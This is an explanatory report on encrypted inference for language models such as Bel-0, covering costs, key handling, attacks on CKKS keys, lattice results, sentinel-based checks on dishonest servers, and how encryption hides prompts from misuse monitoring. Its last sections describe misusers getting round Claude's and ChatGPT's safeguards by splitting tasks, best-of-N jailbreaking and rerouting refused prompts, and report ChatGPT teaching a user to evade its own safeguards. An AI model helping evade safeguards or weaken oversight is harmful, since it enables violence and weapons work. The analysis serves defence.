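PASTA takes much longer to run on a small device than AES does. In *HHEML*, Chan, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore built the client's side of GuardML on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. When they encrypted 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, the client's time fell from 356 milliseconds in software to 6.5 milliseconds on the FPGA.

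The server, which used the GuardML software unchanged, still took 9,397.5 seconds for transciphering and 54.9 seconds to run the model. The accelerator cut about a third of a second from a task of more than two and a half hours. These timings show that the server is the main bottleneck, although Chan and colleagues conclude that it is the client.

The server time also looks too high. Frimpong and colleagues needed about 12 seconds for 128 measurements, and at that rate a 784-pixel image would take about a minute and a half. Even with that shorter server time, the software client would account for less than half a percent of the total time.

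A better reason to build such hardware is to save energy. The chip draws 1.5 watts and takes 1.6 milliseconds to encrypt an image, using about 2.3 thousandths of a joule. An earlier FPGA design, Pasta on Edge, drew 1.2 watts for 3.1 milliseconds, or about 3.7 thousandths of a joule. Chan and colleagues achieved the improvement by adding a second copy of the circuit that generates PASTA's random numbers, which raised the number of logic cells by 45 percent. They also report that versions of Pasta on Edge for custom chips were 43 to 171 times as fast as earlier accelerators for homomorphic encryption. Such gains could matter a great deal for a battery-powered camera, but they don't reduce the server's work.

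### The same comparison for a language model

The figures so far were measured on processors and FPGAs, not simulated, but the models are tiny. The largest test by Elisabeth's designers that Frimpong and colleagues mention used a network that classifies small pictures of clothing. Its accuracy was 84.18 percent, the same as without encryption. A language model has billions of weights and usually a short input. Estimating what the hybrid split would do for one requires combining measurements from separate systems.

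Bel-0 uses plain homomorphic encryption. Belfort reports that a request adds about 0.5 MB of network traffic, nearly all of it the encrypted prompt. Sending this at 5 megabits per second takes 0.8 seconds, and generating 100 tokens takes another 59 seconds. A hybrid scheme that uploaded nothing and added no work for the server would therefore shorten the wait by little more than one percent.

The saving would be larger for tasks with a very short answer. Bel-0 may need only one token to sort a document into a category, and De Poorter says the first token arrives within five seconds. The upload would then take about a seventh of the wait. A long answer adds traffic that the split can't reduce. Sending a 100-token answer one token at a time raises the total from 0.5 MB to 1.4 MB.

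How much a symmetric cipher could shrink the prompt depends on whether the client encrypts token IDs or embeddings. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each ID fits in 17 bits, and a full prompt of 128 tokens takes 128 × 17 = 2,176 bits, or 272 bytes. If the client looks up the embeddings itself, as in most research systems, the prompt becomes 524,288 numbers, or about 1 MB at 16 bits each.

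| What the client sends for 128 tokens | Size | What the server must do before it runs the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Bel-0's homomorphic ciphertext | about 500 kB | No transciphering |
| Token numbers under a symmetric cipher | 272 bytes | Transcipher 128 numbers, then find their embeddings under encryption |
| Embeddings under a symmetric cipher | about 1,050 kB | Transcipher 524,288 numbers |

With embeddings, the hybrid upload would be twice as long as Bel-0's existing upload. The server would also have to transcipher 524,288 numbers, which would take a desktop computer more than 13 hours at GuardML's rate of 12 seconds for 128 numbers.

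Token numbers are far shorter, but the server can't use them directly. It has to turn each one into a one-hot vector and use that to fetch the embedding, as it does for every token it chooses under encryption. Suppose that the vocabulary has only four tokens, numbered 0 to 3, and that the cipher delivers each number as two encrypted bits, a and b. The server computes four products:

(1 − a)(1 − b), (1 − a)b, a(1 − b), ab.

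Token 2 is 10 in binary, so a = 1 and b = 0, and the products are 0, 0, 1 and 0. With 17 bits, each product has 17 factors, which adds five to the multiplicative depth if the server multiplies them in pairs. The server must compute about 128,000 products for each token, or 16 million for a full prompt.

This takes a lot of computation, but not out of proportion to the rest of the model's work. The embedding table holds about 7 percent of the model's weights, so using it for the prompt might add about 7 percent to the matrix arithmetic, on top of the work of building the one-hot vectors.

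The size of Bel-0's requests suggests that it already sends token numbers or something similarly compact. If it sent embeddings, 128 tokens would produce 524,288 values, and a 0.5 MB request would have only one byte for each, leaving no room for the data that encryption adds. Those embeddings would also fill 16 ciphertexts of typical size, but Belfort's need to split longer prompts across several ciphertexts implies that one is enough at present.

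Half a megabyte is very small for a CKKS ciphertext, which took 6.5 MB in the earlier example. Plain HE can reach that size without a symmetric cipher. The client can replace one of the ciphertext's two polynomials with a seed, as in seeded LWE. It can also send a ciphertext with very few levels, which has much shorter coefficients, and the server can restore the levels by bootstrapping. With both methods, the remaining polynomial could have 65,536 coefficients of 64 bits, or 0.52 MB. That matches Bel-0's traffic, but it doesn't prove that Belfort uses these methods.

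The hybrid split would therefore shrink an upload that is already small. Because Bel-0 runs on CKKS, it would need a cipher such as HERA or Rubato, and transciphering would take nearly as much computation as one bootstrapping, or about 20 milliseconds on an H100. The server could prepare the keystream before the prompt arrived, so transciphering a prompt of token numbers might add little to the total computation. But the split could save at most 0.8 seconds per request, and the client would first have to upload its encrypted symmetric key. If that key took 1.8 MB, as in GuardML, the split would not save bandwidth until the fourth prompt.

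### 45 gigabytes of keys

The evaluation keys are much larger than the prompts. Belfort says they total about 45 GB for each secret key. The public preview needs only one set because all users share a key, but a private service would need a separate set for each user or organisation. Testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys.

At 5 megabits per second, 45 GB of keys takes 20 hours to upload. That is as much data as 90,000 encrypted prompts, which someone asking 20 questions a day would take more than 12 years to send. An operator with a million such users would have to store 45 petabytes of keys and load a user's 45 GB into its machines whenever that user asked a question.

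The hybrid split does not reduce the evaluation keys that the user must upload. The server needs them to run the model, however the prompt is encrypted, and also for transciphering. For a user with a slow connection, a private chatbot first requires a smaller set of keys or a way to deliver them without uploading them.

With a faster model, uploading would take up a larger share of the wait. If Bel-0 ran ten times as fast, 100 tokens would take about six seconds, and the 0.8 seconds of uploading would be 12 percent of the wait. A longer prompt would not increase that share in the same way. It needs more ciphertexts, but the computation grows at least as quickly, because every layer processes every token and attention compares tokens with each other.

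### Where the split pays

For someone waiting for an answer, the split pays when

(data saved) ÷ (upload speed) > (extra time on the server).

A slow radio link can meet this condition. If a remote sensor sends one of the 200-number lists from the PASTA experiment at 20 kilobits per second, the 7.4 MB homomorphic ciphertext takes 49 minutes to send, while the 1.5 kB symmetric ciphertext takes 0.6 seconds. With the symmetric ciphertext, the server spends an extra ten minutes, but the answer still arrives 39 minutes earlier.

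Many sensors don't need a quick answer. A device that records all day and gets a report the next morning benefits from sending less data, and the server can work overnight. If the results can be combined into one short report, the download stays small too.

Stored records are perhaps the strongest case for the hybrid split. A sensor that sends a 200-number list every minute produces 525,600 lists in a year. They would fill 3.9 TB as nearly empty homomorphic ciphertexts, but only 790 MB as symmetric ciphertexts. The operator can store the symmetric ciphertexts and transcipher a record only when someone wants to compute on it. If most records are never needed, the server also avoids most of the transciphering work.

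Images fall in between. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image recognition, contains about 150,000 values and would fill five CKKS ciphertexts of 6.5 MB each. Uploading them at 5 megabits per second would take 52 seconds. Encrypted with a symmetric cipher at two bytes per value, the picture would upload in half a second. But at GuardML's rate, a desktop computer would need almost four hours to transcipher it, so the hybrid method would give the user an earlier answer only if the server were several hundred times as fast as the desktop.

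In all these cases the client gets the savings and the operator pays for the extra computing. An operator has reason to accept this if its customers' devices couldn't use the service otherwise. It has much less reason if its customers type short questions on phones and laptops, which can already encrypt and send a prompt the size of Bel-0's in about a second.

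## What does the operator still learn, and what must the user still trust?

The privacy of the prompt depends on indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA), whether the client uses plain or hybrid homomorphic encryption. Cryptographers define this formal guarantee as a game between an attacker and a referee.

1. The referee generates the keys and gives the attacker everything the server would hold: the public key, the evaluation key and, in a hybrid scheme, the encrypted symmetric key.
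2. The attacker obtains encryptions of any messages they like, then picks two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The referee tosses a coin and encrypts one of the two.
4. The attacker guesses which one it was.

An attacker who guesses at random whether a ciphertext encrypts m₀ or m₁ is right half the time. The scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power does noticeably better, even when the two messages have very different contents. Encryption therefore has to be randomized, because otherwise the attacker could encrypt m₀ again and compare the result with the ciphertext.

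The guarantee also covers the model's intermediate values and the answer. The server computes these from the encrypted prompt without using any secret, so the attacker in the game could compute them too. If the encrypted attention scores revealed anything about the prompt, the attacker could run the model on the referee's ciphertext and use the scores to win.

The security definition covers only pairs of messages of equal length, so a scheme can satisfy it and still reveal length. It also assumes that the attacker lacks the secret key and never sees what the client decrypts. A real service can violate any of these conditions.

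### What stays in view

Belfort acknowledges that its server sees the time, network address and size of a request. A commercial operator would also know which account is paying, the model requested and the number of requests made from that account.

Hybrid encryption reveals slightly more through message size than purely homomorphic encryption does. A homomorphic ciphertext is the same size whether the client fills five slots or 32,768, so short and long prompts look alike. But a stream cipher's output is exactly as long as its input, so an observer could count the tokens in a prompt by dividing the ciphertext's length by 17 bits per token. The client can prevent this by padding every prompt to 128 tokens, which is only 272 bytes.

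The length of the answer is harder to hide. The server can't read the tokens, so it can't see the marker that ends the answer. It can generate tokens up to the limit every time, but then a one-word answer from Bel-0 would take almost four minutes. Otherwise the client has to tell the server when to stop, which reveals the length. Stopping only at multiples of, say, 50 tokens would be a reasonable compromise.

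Evaluation keys also identify the user. The server can compute on a user's ciphertext only with the evaluation keys that match that user's secret key, so it knows which set of keys each request belongs to. Someone who hides their network address still uses the same 45 GB of keys, so the operator can link all their requests. New keys would break the link, but the user would have to sit through another very long upload.

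### Who holds Bel-0's key

All users of the public Bel-0 preview share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext from the preview can decrypt it. Belfort designed the system so that only the user holds the key, and De Poorter describes it that way in the company's announcement. The preview's front page nevertheless tells visitors that "only you can read the answer".

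Belfort's public preview uses a single key stored on the company's server because generating keys takes an hour, according to 4Nieuws's summary of WIRED's test. In a real service, this would let Belfort decrypt conversations. WIRED advised readers not to trust the preview with secrets, and Belfiore (2026), in *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions*, also warned that the demo does not yet protect what users write.

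Belfort says it uses a shared key because of the storage that separate evaluation keys for every user would need. This is consistent with WIRED's report that a visitor who wanted a private key would have to wait an hour for it and then upload the evaluation keys. Belfort calls the shared key a choice for the preview, not a limit of the system. Because the key is shared, Belfort's front page asks people not to submit real sensitive data.

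The preview therefore shows that a language model can run on encrypted prompts, but it doesn't keep those prompts private. In the IND-CPA game, an attacker with the secret key wins every time, however strong the encryption. Belfort says that future releases will give each user or organisation its own key, generated on its own device. If an organisation's employees share one key, the operator can't read their prompts, but any colleague who has the key and obtains the ciphertexts can.

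### The program that does the encrypting

The client software has access to the unencrypted prompt and the secret key, so users have to trust it completely. In Bel-0, this software is JavaScript on a web page that Belfort serves. The operator of such a page, or an intruder who had taken over the website, could send one user a version that also transmits the secret key, and the user would be unlikely to notice.

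An installed program with published source code is safer, because outsiders can inspect it and everyone gets the same version. Users would still have to trust somebody, but a program on their own device is much easier to examine than the inside of an operator's data centre.

### Did the server run the right model?

IND-CPA security keeps encrypted data secret but doesn't guarantee that the result is correct. Belfort points out that its server could run a different model and return the result as a valid encryption. An operator might do this to save money, by charging for a large model and running a small one. Conventional AI services don't prove which model they ran either, but their staff can spot bad answers, and encryption removes that informal safeguard.

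A zero-knowledge proof could show that the server did the right computation without revealing anything else. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best such methods are thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, and proposes a check that uses the encryption and needs less computation.

1. A trusted party runs the genuine model on many short sequences of three tokens and publishes the scores it gives to every word in its vocabulary.
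2. The client picks one of these sequences at random and hides its three tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the prompt.
3. An encrypted attention mask keeps the sentinels and the real tokens from affecting each other.
4. The server runs the model and returns encrypted scores for all positions.
5. The client decrypts them and compares the scores at the sentinels with the published ones.

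The server can't tell which tokens are sentinels. In a prompt of 100 tokens, it would guess all three positions correctly about once in 177,000 attempts. Pal and colleagues compared the scores of honest and dishonest servers by adding up the differences over the whole vocabulary at the three positions. Rerunning the same model gave a total of at most 10.91. A single step of extra training gave at least 471, and swapping one Llama model for another of a different size gave at least 329,096. They recommend rejecting any answer whose total exceeds 15 to 20.

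The check is weaker against a server that runs the right model on only part of the prompt. A server that drops one of 103 tokens keeps all three sentinels 97 percent of the time, though it saves almost no computation. If it drops half the tokens, it still passes about one time in eight.

Under CKKS, an honest server would probably fail the check. For Llama, the check allows a total difference of 20 across about 385,000 scores, an average of 0.00005 each, and the polynomials that replace softmax and other functions probably cause larger errors than that. A looser limit would still expose a change of model, where the average difference is about 0.86, but might miss a light retraining, where it is about 0.001. The scores for 103 positions would also fill some 400 ciphertexts for each token the client wants to check. The method seems better suited to spot checks than to checking every answer.

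### Altered messages

An attacker who can't read messages encrypted with a stream cipher or AES in counter mode can still alter them. In *E2E near-standard and practical authenticated transciphering*, Aharoni, Drucker and colleagues fixed this weakness with AES-GCM, a standard mode that attaches to each message a tag that only someone with the key can compute.

Normally the recipient checks a message's authentication tag and discards the message if the tag is wrong. A server that computes on encrypted data can't read the result of this check. Instead, it produces an encrypted bit that is 1 if the received and computed tags match and 0 otherwise. It then multiplies the data by this bit, which turns a forged message into zeros.

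In CKKS the bits are only approximately 0 or 1, and the errors grow with each operation, so the server has to push the values back toward 0 and 1 from time to time with a clean-up polynomial. One such polynomial, 3x² − 2x³, turns 0.1 into 0.028 and 0.9 into 0.972. Aharoni and colleagues saved time by cleaning up after several operations instead of after each one.

On one GPU, transciphering 512 KB of data took 1.65 minutes with plain counter mode and 6.95 minutes with AES-GCM, so the integrity check roughly quadrupled the time. These times work out to 3 and 13 milliseconds per block, which is remarkably fast for homomorphic AES but depends on processing tens of thousands of blocks together. An image less than a third as large took the same 1.65 minutes in counter mode, and a short prompt would presumably take about as long.

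For a chatbot, it is simpler for the client to sign the symmetric ciphertext, as in GuardML, and for the server to check the signature before transciphering, which requires no homomorphic computation. Checking tags under encryption makes more sense for archives that already use AES-GCM, such as a hospital's stored records. Neither method stops a dishonest operator from skipping the check or swapping the model.

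### When decrypted results get back to the server

The attacker in the IND-CPA game never sees anything the client has decrypted, so the guarantee no longer applies if decrypted results reach the server. In the toy scheme with the secret key 57, for example, a dishonest server could ignore the question and return the pair (0, 1). The client would compute 0 + 57 × 1 = 57 and take the last digit, 7, as the answer. If the client's software then sent this answer to the server, it would reveal the last digit of the secret key, and a handful of such answers would reveal the rest.

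In CKKS, even an honest result can be dangerous. Math ∩ Programming's *CKKS — Addition and Multiplication* (2026) gives the form of a ciphertext as a pair (c₀, c₁) with

c₀ = −c₁s + m + e,

where m is the message and e the noise. Decryption adds c₁s and yields m + e. In BGV the client then strips off the noise, but in CKKS the noise stays in the last digits of the result. Anyone who sees the exact result and the ciphertext knows everything in the equation except s.

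In the toy scheme, a server with the ciphertext (5,931, 1,300) that also learned the remainder 23, and not just the digit 3, could write

5,931 + 1,300s = 23 (modulo 10,001),

which has only one solution, s = 57.

Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio described this attack in 2021 and recovered keys from several widely used software libraries. They also proposed a stricter version of the game, IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker sees decrypted results of honest computations. The main remedy is for the client to add fresh random noise before sharing a result, enough to hide the original noise, though this reduces precision somewhat. The amount is easy to get wrong, and later attacks recovered keys where developers had allowed for typical errors instead of the worst case. Other researchers showed that exact schemes such as BFV and BGV have the same problem when their parameters permit occasional decryption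 errors.

Quoting an encrypted chatbot's answer doesn't expose a user to the CKKS attack, because the client removes the noise when it rounds the output to whole tokens. The risk is greater for services that return numbers. A customer who decrypts a credit score and sends all its digits back to the company that computed it may be giving the company part of an equation for the key. A user who publishes the decrypted scores from a sentinel check to prove that the operator cheated takes the same risk.

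Outside tools can also reveal part of a conversation. Many current assistants search the web or query databases while they answer. Under encryption, the server can't read the model's search query, so the client has to decrypt it, send it to the search engine and encrypt the results for the server. The search engine then receives the query and the user's network address. If the same company runs both the model and the search engine, it learns part of the conversation. The model's operator can also tell from the extra upload that the model used a tool. Bel-0 largely avoids the issue for now, since its limit of 128 tokens per prompt leaves hardly any room for search results.

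The lack of proof that the operator ran the computation correctly is also more serious when the model can use tools. A dishonest operator could alter the model so that it quotes the user's prompt in search queries, or requests a web page from a server the operator controls, with the prompt in the address. The client would decrypt the request and carry it out. Asking the user to approve each request would help if the user reads them.

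### The lattices underneath

All this assumes that nobody can recover the secret key from the ciphertexts and evaluation keys alone. Aharoni and colleagues note that BFV, BGV and CKKS rely on Ring-LWE, a version of the learning with errors problem that uses polynomials instead of single numbers. The polynomials make ciphertexts compact and packing possible. They also give the underlying lattice a regular structure, which cryptographers have long suspected could help an attacker.

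In November 2026, an AI model at Anthropic found a way to use that structure. Its quantum algorithm solves certain problems on structured lattices much faster than expected as the polynomials get longer. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three independent researchers confirmed the attack.

Most of the discussion has concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards for exchanging keys and signing data that should withstand quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, gives the running time in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) as roughly

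n^(poly(k) · log n),

where n is the degree of the structure, which sets the length of the polynomials, and k is the rank, or number of components. For a fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows far more slowly than an exponential. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, doubling n from 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶ would raise the cost from 2²²⁵ to 2²⁵⁶ steps, whereas an exponential cost would be squared.

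The standards are safe for now. CIRG estimates that even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack is useful only at extremely large degrees, while the standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. However, CIRG expects the attack to improve soon.

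That reassurance applies less well to homomorphic encryption, which CIRG doesn't discuss. CIRG notes that the speedup grows with n, and that ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security by adding components while n stays at 256. Homomorphic schemes generally use a single component and a very large n. The table combines the CKKS example from the start with typical figures from Nigel Smart's *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*.

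| Scheme | Degree or dimension n | Modulus |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | 256, with two to four components | about 2¹² |
| TFHE | under 2¹¹ | 2⁶⁴ |
| CKKS, earlier example | 2¹⁶ | 2⁴⁰⁰ |
| BGV with great depth | 2¹⁵ or 2¹⁶ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |

BFV, BGV and CKKS therefore fall in the range where the new algorithm improves most relative to older ones, but none of these assessments shows whether it outperforms them there. The attack applies to only some versions of Ring-LWE, and Ryan stresses that its success depends strongly on the modulus and the size of the noise. Homomorphic schemes use an enormous modulus compared with their noise, to leave room for multiplications, and this already makes the lattice problem easier at any given n.

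The schemes fell in the same order during a false alarm in 2024, when a paper claimed a fast quantum attack on learning with errors. Its author withdrew the claim after others found a mistake. Before the withdrawal, Smart had worked out that the attack should apply to BGV but would need considerable improvement to reach TFHE. A contributor to the forum of OpenFHE, a homomorphic encryption library, extended the comparison in *The Paper*. BFV and CKKS looked as exposed as BGV, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA, then called Kyber and Dilithium, looked as safe as TFHE. If someone improves Anthropic's algorithm enough to matter, the schemes that run encrypted language models may well become vulnerable before the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards do.

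At first, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, took the result more seriously than CIRG did. In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), written before the paper came out, he concluded that Ring-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, and he expected the field to retreat to unstructured lattices. He later added that the computation required also grows exponentially with the rank, so the effect on encryption might depend heavily on whether anyone can reduce that growth (update quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Tsai, 2026). A high rank therefore offers some protection, but homomorphic schemes with a single component get the least.

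Switching to unstructured lattices would also be harder for homomorphic schemes. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on these lattices, and CIRG considers some of Anthropic's other findings evidence in their favor. But without polynomials, homomorphic encryption would lose its efficient packing, and ciphertexts and evaluation keys would become much larger. CIRG also recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. Two devices can do this when they exchange a key, by mixing the results of two methods. But a server can't compute on a prompt wrapped in a second, non-homomorphic layer, and all four families of homomorphic schemes in use depend on some form of learning with errors.

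Conventional computers could become a threat too. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that would run on them in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Faisal reports that Bel-0 has a stated security level of 128 bits, meaning that the best known attack should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. That figure depends on which attacks are known, so operators will have to recalculate it as new ones are found.

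On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found other weaknesses, in cryptography that protects the internet today. These are unrelated to the lattice results, and the companies have not published the details. If the weaknesses affect TLS, an eavesdropper who got through it would still find only homomorphically encrypted ciphertext. But a client like Bel-0's also reaches the user over TLS, and an attacker who could tamper with that connection could replace the client before it encrypted anything.

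## What is lost when no one can read the prompts?

An operator that can't read prompts can't check them for misuse. The large operators check in several stages, and OpenAI applied most of them to the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, the Tumbler Ridge shooter. In June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, an automated system flagged the account. Staff then reviewed whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not contact the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described these steps in a letter to Canada's AI minister after the shooting.

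OpenAI also has a system that looks for banned users who open new accounts. It missed Van Rootselaar's second account, which the company found only after her name became public. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has since made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a method or a time. O'Leary also wrote that the company would refer the same account today. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026.

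Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Its automated safeguards and investigators had identified the accounts, and it used the findings to improve its classifiers, the programs that sort text into harmful and harmless. Operators also look for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day.

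Some misuse is visible only when an operator compares many prompts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Anthropic therefore keeps all prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days. Its staff can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that automated systems flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

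### What the prompts revealed

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how the company learned of a wider campaign against critics of the Chinese government from this user's requests to edit reports. The campaign had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines. OpenAI's investigators found matching posts about Takaichi online, most of which had hardly any views.

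Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers on a guided rocket and two missile programs. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests. To get others through, the group hid the purpose of the software and split the work so that the purpose wasn't apparent from any single session. It was apparent from the sessions as a whole, as was the fact that the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, because someone asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong.

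In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that was running more than 4,700 invented dating personas on Claude and advertising them as real people. Over two weeks, the personas wrote to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and nothing in a conversation showed that the other person was being deceived.

Another of Anthropic's cases comes close to testing what happens when no one can read the prompts. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that provided AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its users' prompts through a service with zero data retention, which hid them from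 later review. But its developers built the software using other accounts that did retain data, and Anthropic learned about the hidden traffic from those prompts, in which the developers discussed their customers' frustration with the classifiers.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developers returned within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through partners with zero retention. The developers also changed the platform so that prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

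The companies chose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its own are not typical. The cases show that reading prompts can expose operations that refusing requests alone would not, but they don't measure how much misuse goes unnoticed even when an operator can read everything.

### Contracts that limit reading

Zero data retention already takes away part of this monitoring. OpenAI makes customers with such contracts responsible for their own users' compliance with its policies. It can impose what it calls Safety Retention on a customer if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. For particular models, OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag, and staff may read it. A milder arrangement keeps encrypted logs, which software checks and staff read only if the law requires it.

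Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default refused to offer zero data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The rule also applies when customers use these models through another company's cloud. For example, Amazon's cloud service, AWS, made Claude Fable 5 unavailable to customers who had not agreed to share data with Anthropic.

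This rule now has exceptions too. Some businesses may temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic is preparing a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI is introducing a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Its software looks for patterns across a customer's stored conversations and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. A customer who disputes an alert can show OpenAI the conversation.

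Under all these contracts, software still reads every prompt. Anthropic's real-time classifiers check all traffic, including traffic with zero retention, and in the chikungunya case they continued to block requests. Zero retention prevents later review of the prompts. Homomorphic encryption would also prevent the real-time check, because the operator's ordinary classifiers would receive only ciphertext.

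### What US law allows and requires

Operators in the United States have considerable freedom to monitor their users but little obligation to do so. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which restricts companies from accessing their users' communications but has several exceptions. A company may access them with the user's consent, in the ordinary course of business, or to protect its own rights and property. It may also disclose them to the authorities under valid legal process, or if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

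Companies usually obtain consent through their privacy policies, and critics often question whether that is enough. The ruling on Van Rootselaar's conversations showed that it is also uncertain how far the act covers chatbots.

The emergency exception permits warning the police but does not clearly require it. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). In December 2026 OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, arguing that it doesn't have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

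The law is stricter for child sexual abuse material. A provider that finds such material must report it but has no duty to search for it. US appeals courts have upheld this arrangement because the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, restricts only the government. One court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". If the government forced companies to search, they might count as its agents.

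De Mello Barreto points out that if a law requires companies only to report the abuse material they find, a company can avoid reporting by not looking for it. Meta reports abuse material that it finds on public Facebook pages, but it can't find any in WhatsApp messages because it can't read them. De Mello Barreto names homomorphic encryption as a way AI companies might similarly make themselves unable to read conversations. The law, as the commentary describes it, would not forbid this.

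Congress could change this by requiring operators to keep records. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 already makes banks record their customers' identities and transactions, and report large transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government needed legal process to see the records and because the rules covered specific kinds of transactions. De Mello Barreto thinks a similar law for AI might survive if it focused on catastrophic misuse.

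Such a law would face a harder constitutional test than the banking law did. Courts long held that people give up their expectation of privacy when they hand information to a company. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected the location records that phone companies hold, partly because those records are revealing and comprehensive, and because phones produce them automatically. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal intimate thoughts more directly than a person's movements do. They fit the criterion of automatic collection less well, since people choose to type each question, and de Mello Barreto calls this the weakest part of the case for protecting them. That could change as AI becomes a standard part of phones and office software.

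### Which safeguards survive

Homomorphic encryption, hybrid or not, hides the content of prompts and answers but does not change the account or the model. It therefore affects some existing safeguards much more than others.

| Safeguard | With encrypted prompts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Remain | The same model runs |
| Identity and payment checks, regional blocks | Remain | They use account data |
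| Rate limits | Remain | The server can count requests |
| Bans | Remain, with less evidence | The operator controls access |
| Links between accounts | Remain in part | Payment details and network addresses are visible, content is not |
| Classifiers that read prompts and answers | Lost in their present form | They receive ciphertext |
| Human review and investigation | Lost | Staff have no key |
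| Searches for patterns in stored prompts | Lost | Stored ciphertexts are unreadable |
| Police referrals based on a conversation | Lost | The operator doesn't know what the user wrote |

Encryption should leave refusals almost unchanged, since it very rarely alters the tokens that Bel-0 picks. But refusals work best when a request is plainly malicious. Anthropic describes an Iranian group that built malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the group broke the work into small tasks and spread them over later sessions.

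Persistent users can also get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Yet *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that a journalist who obtained some of the conversations found that ChatGPT had taught Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has acknowledged that its model's safety behavior can deteriorate in long conversations. On an encrypted service, no reviewer would have seen that the same person kept trying, so the model would have been the only obstacle.

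Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits variations of a forbidden prompt until one gets an answer, is harder to stop when the operator can't read prompts. Suppose each variation has a 0.5 percent chance of working, independently of the others. An attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. If a classifier notices the attempts and the operator closes the account after 20, the chance is about 10 percent. An operator that can't read prompts could limit every user to 50 a day, but the attacker could still make 300 attempts in six days. The operator also wouldn't learn which variation worked, so it couldn't correct the weakness until its own testers found it.

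Account data can reveal more than one might expect. One scientist who worked on bird flu reached Claude through a rented US server, with an automatically generated username and an email address from a privacy-focused provider. Another account, which helped write a grant application on poxviruses, logged in through proxies it shared with a banned group of fake accounts, and turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen customers. An operator could observe these account details without reading a prompt. When Anthropic banned the accounts used for research on venoms and toxins, its stated reason was that they came from regions where it doesn't offer its service.

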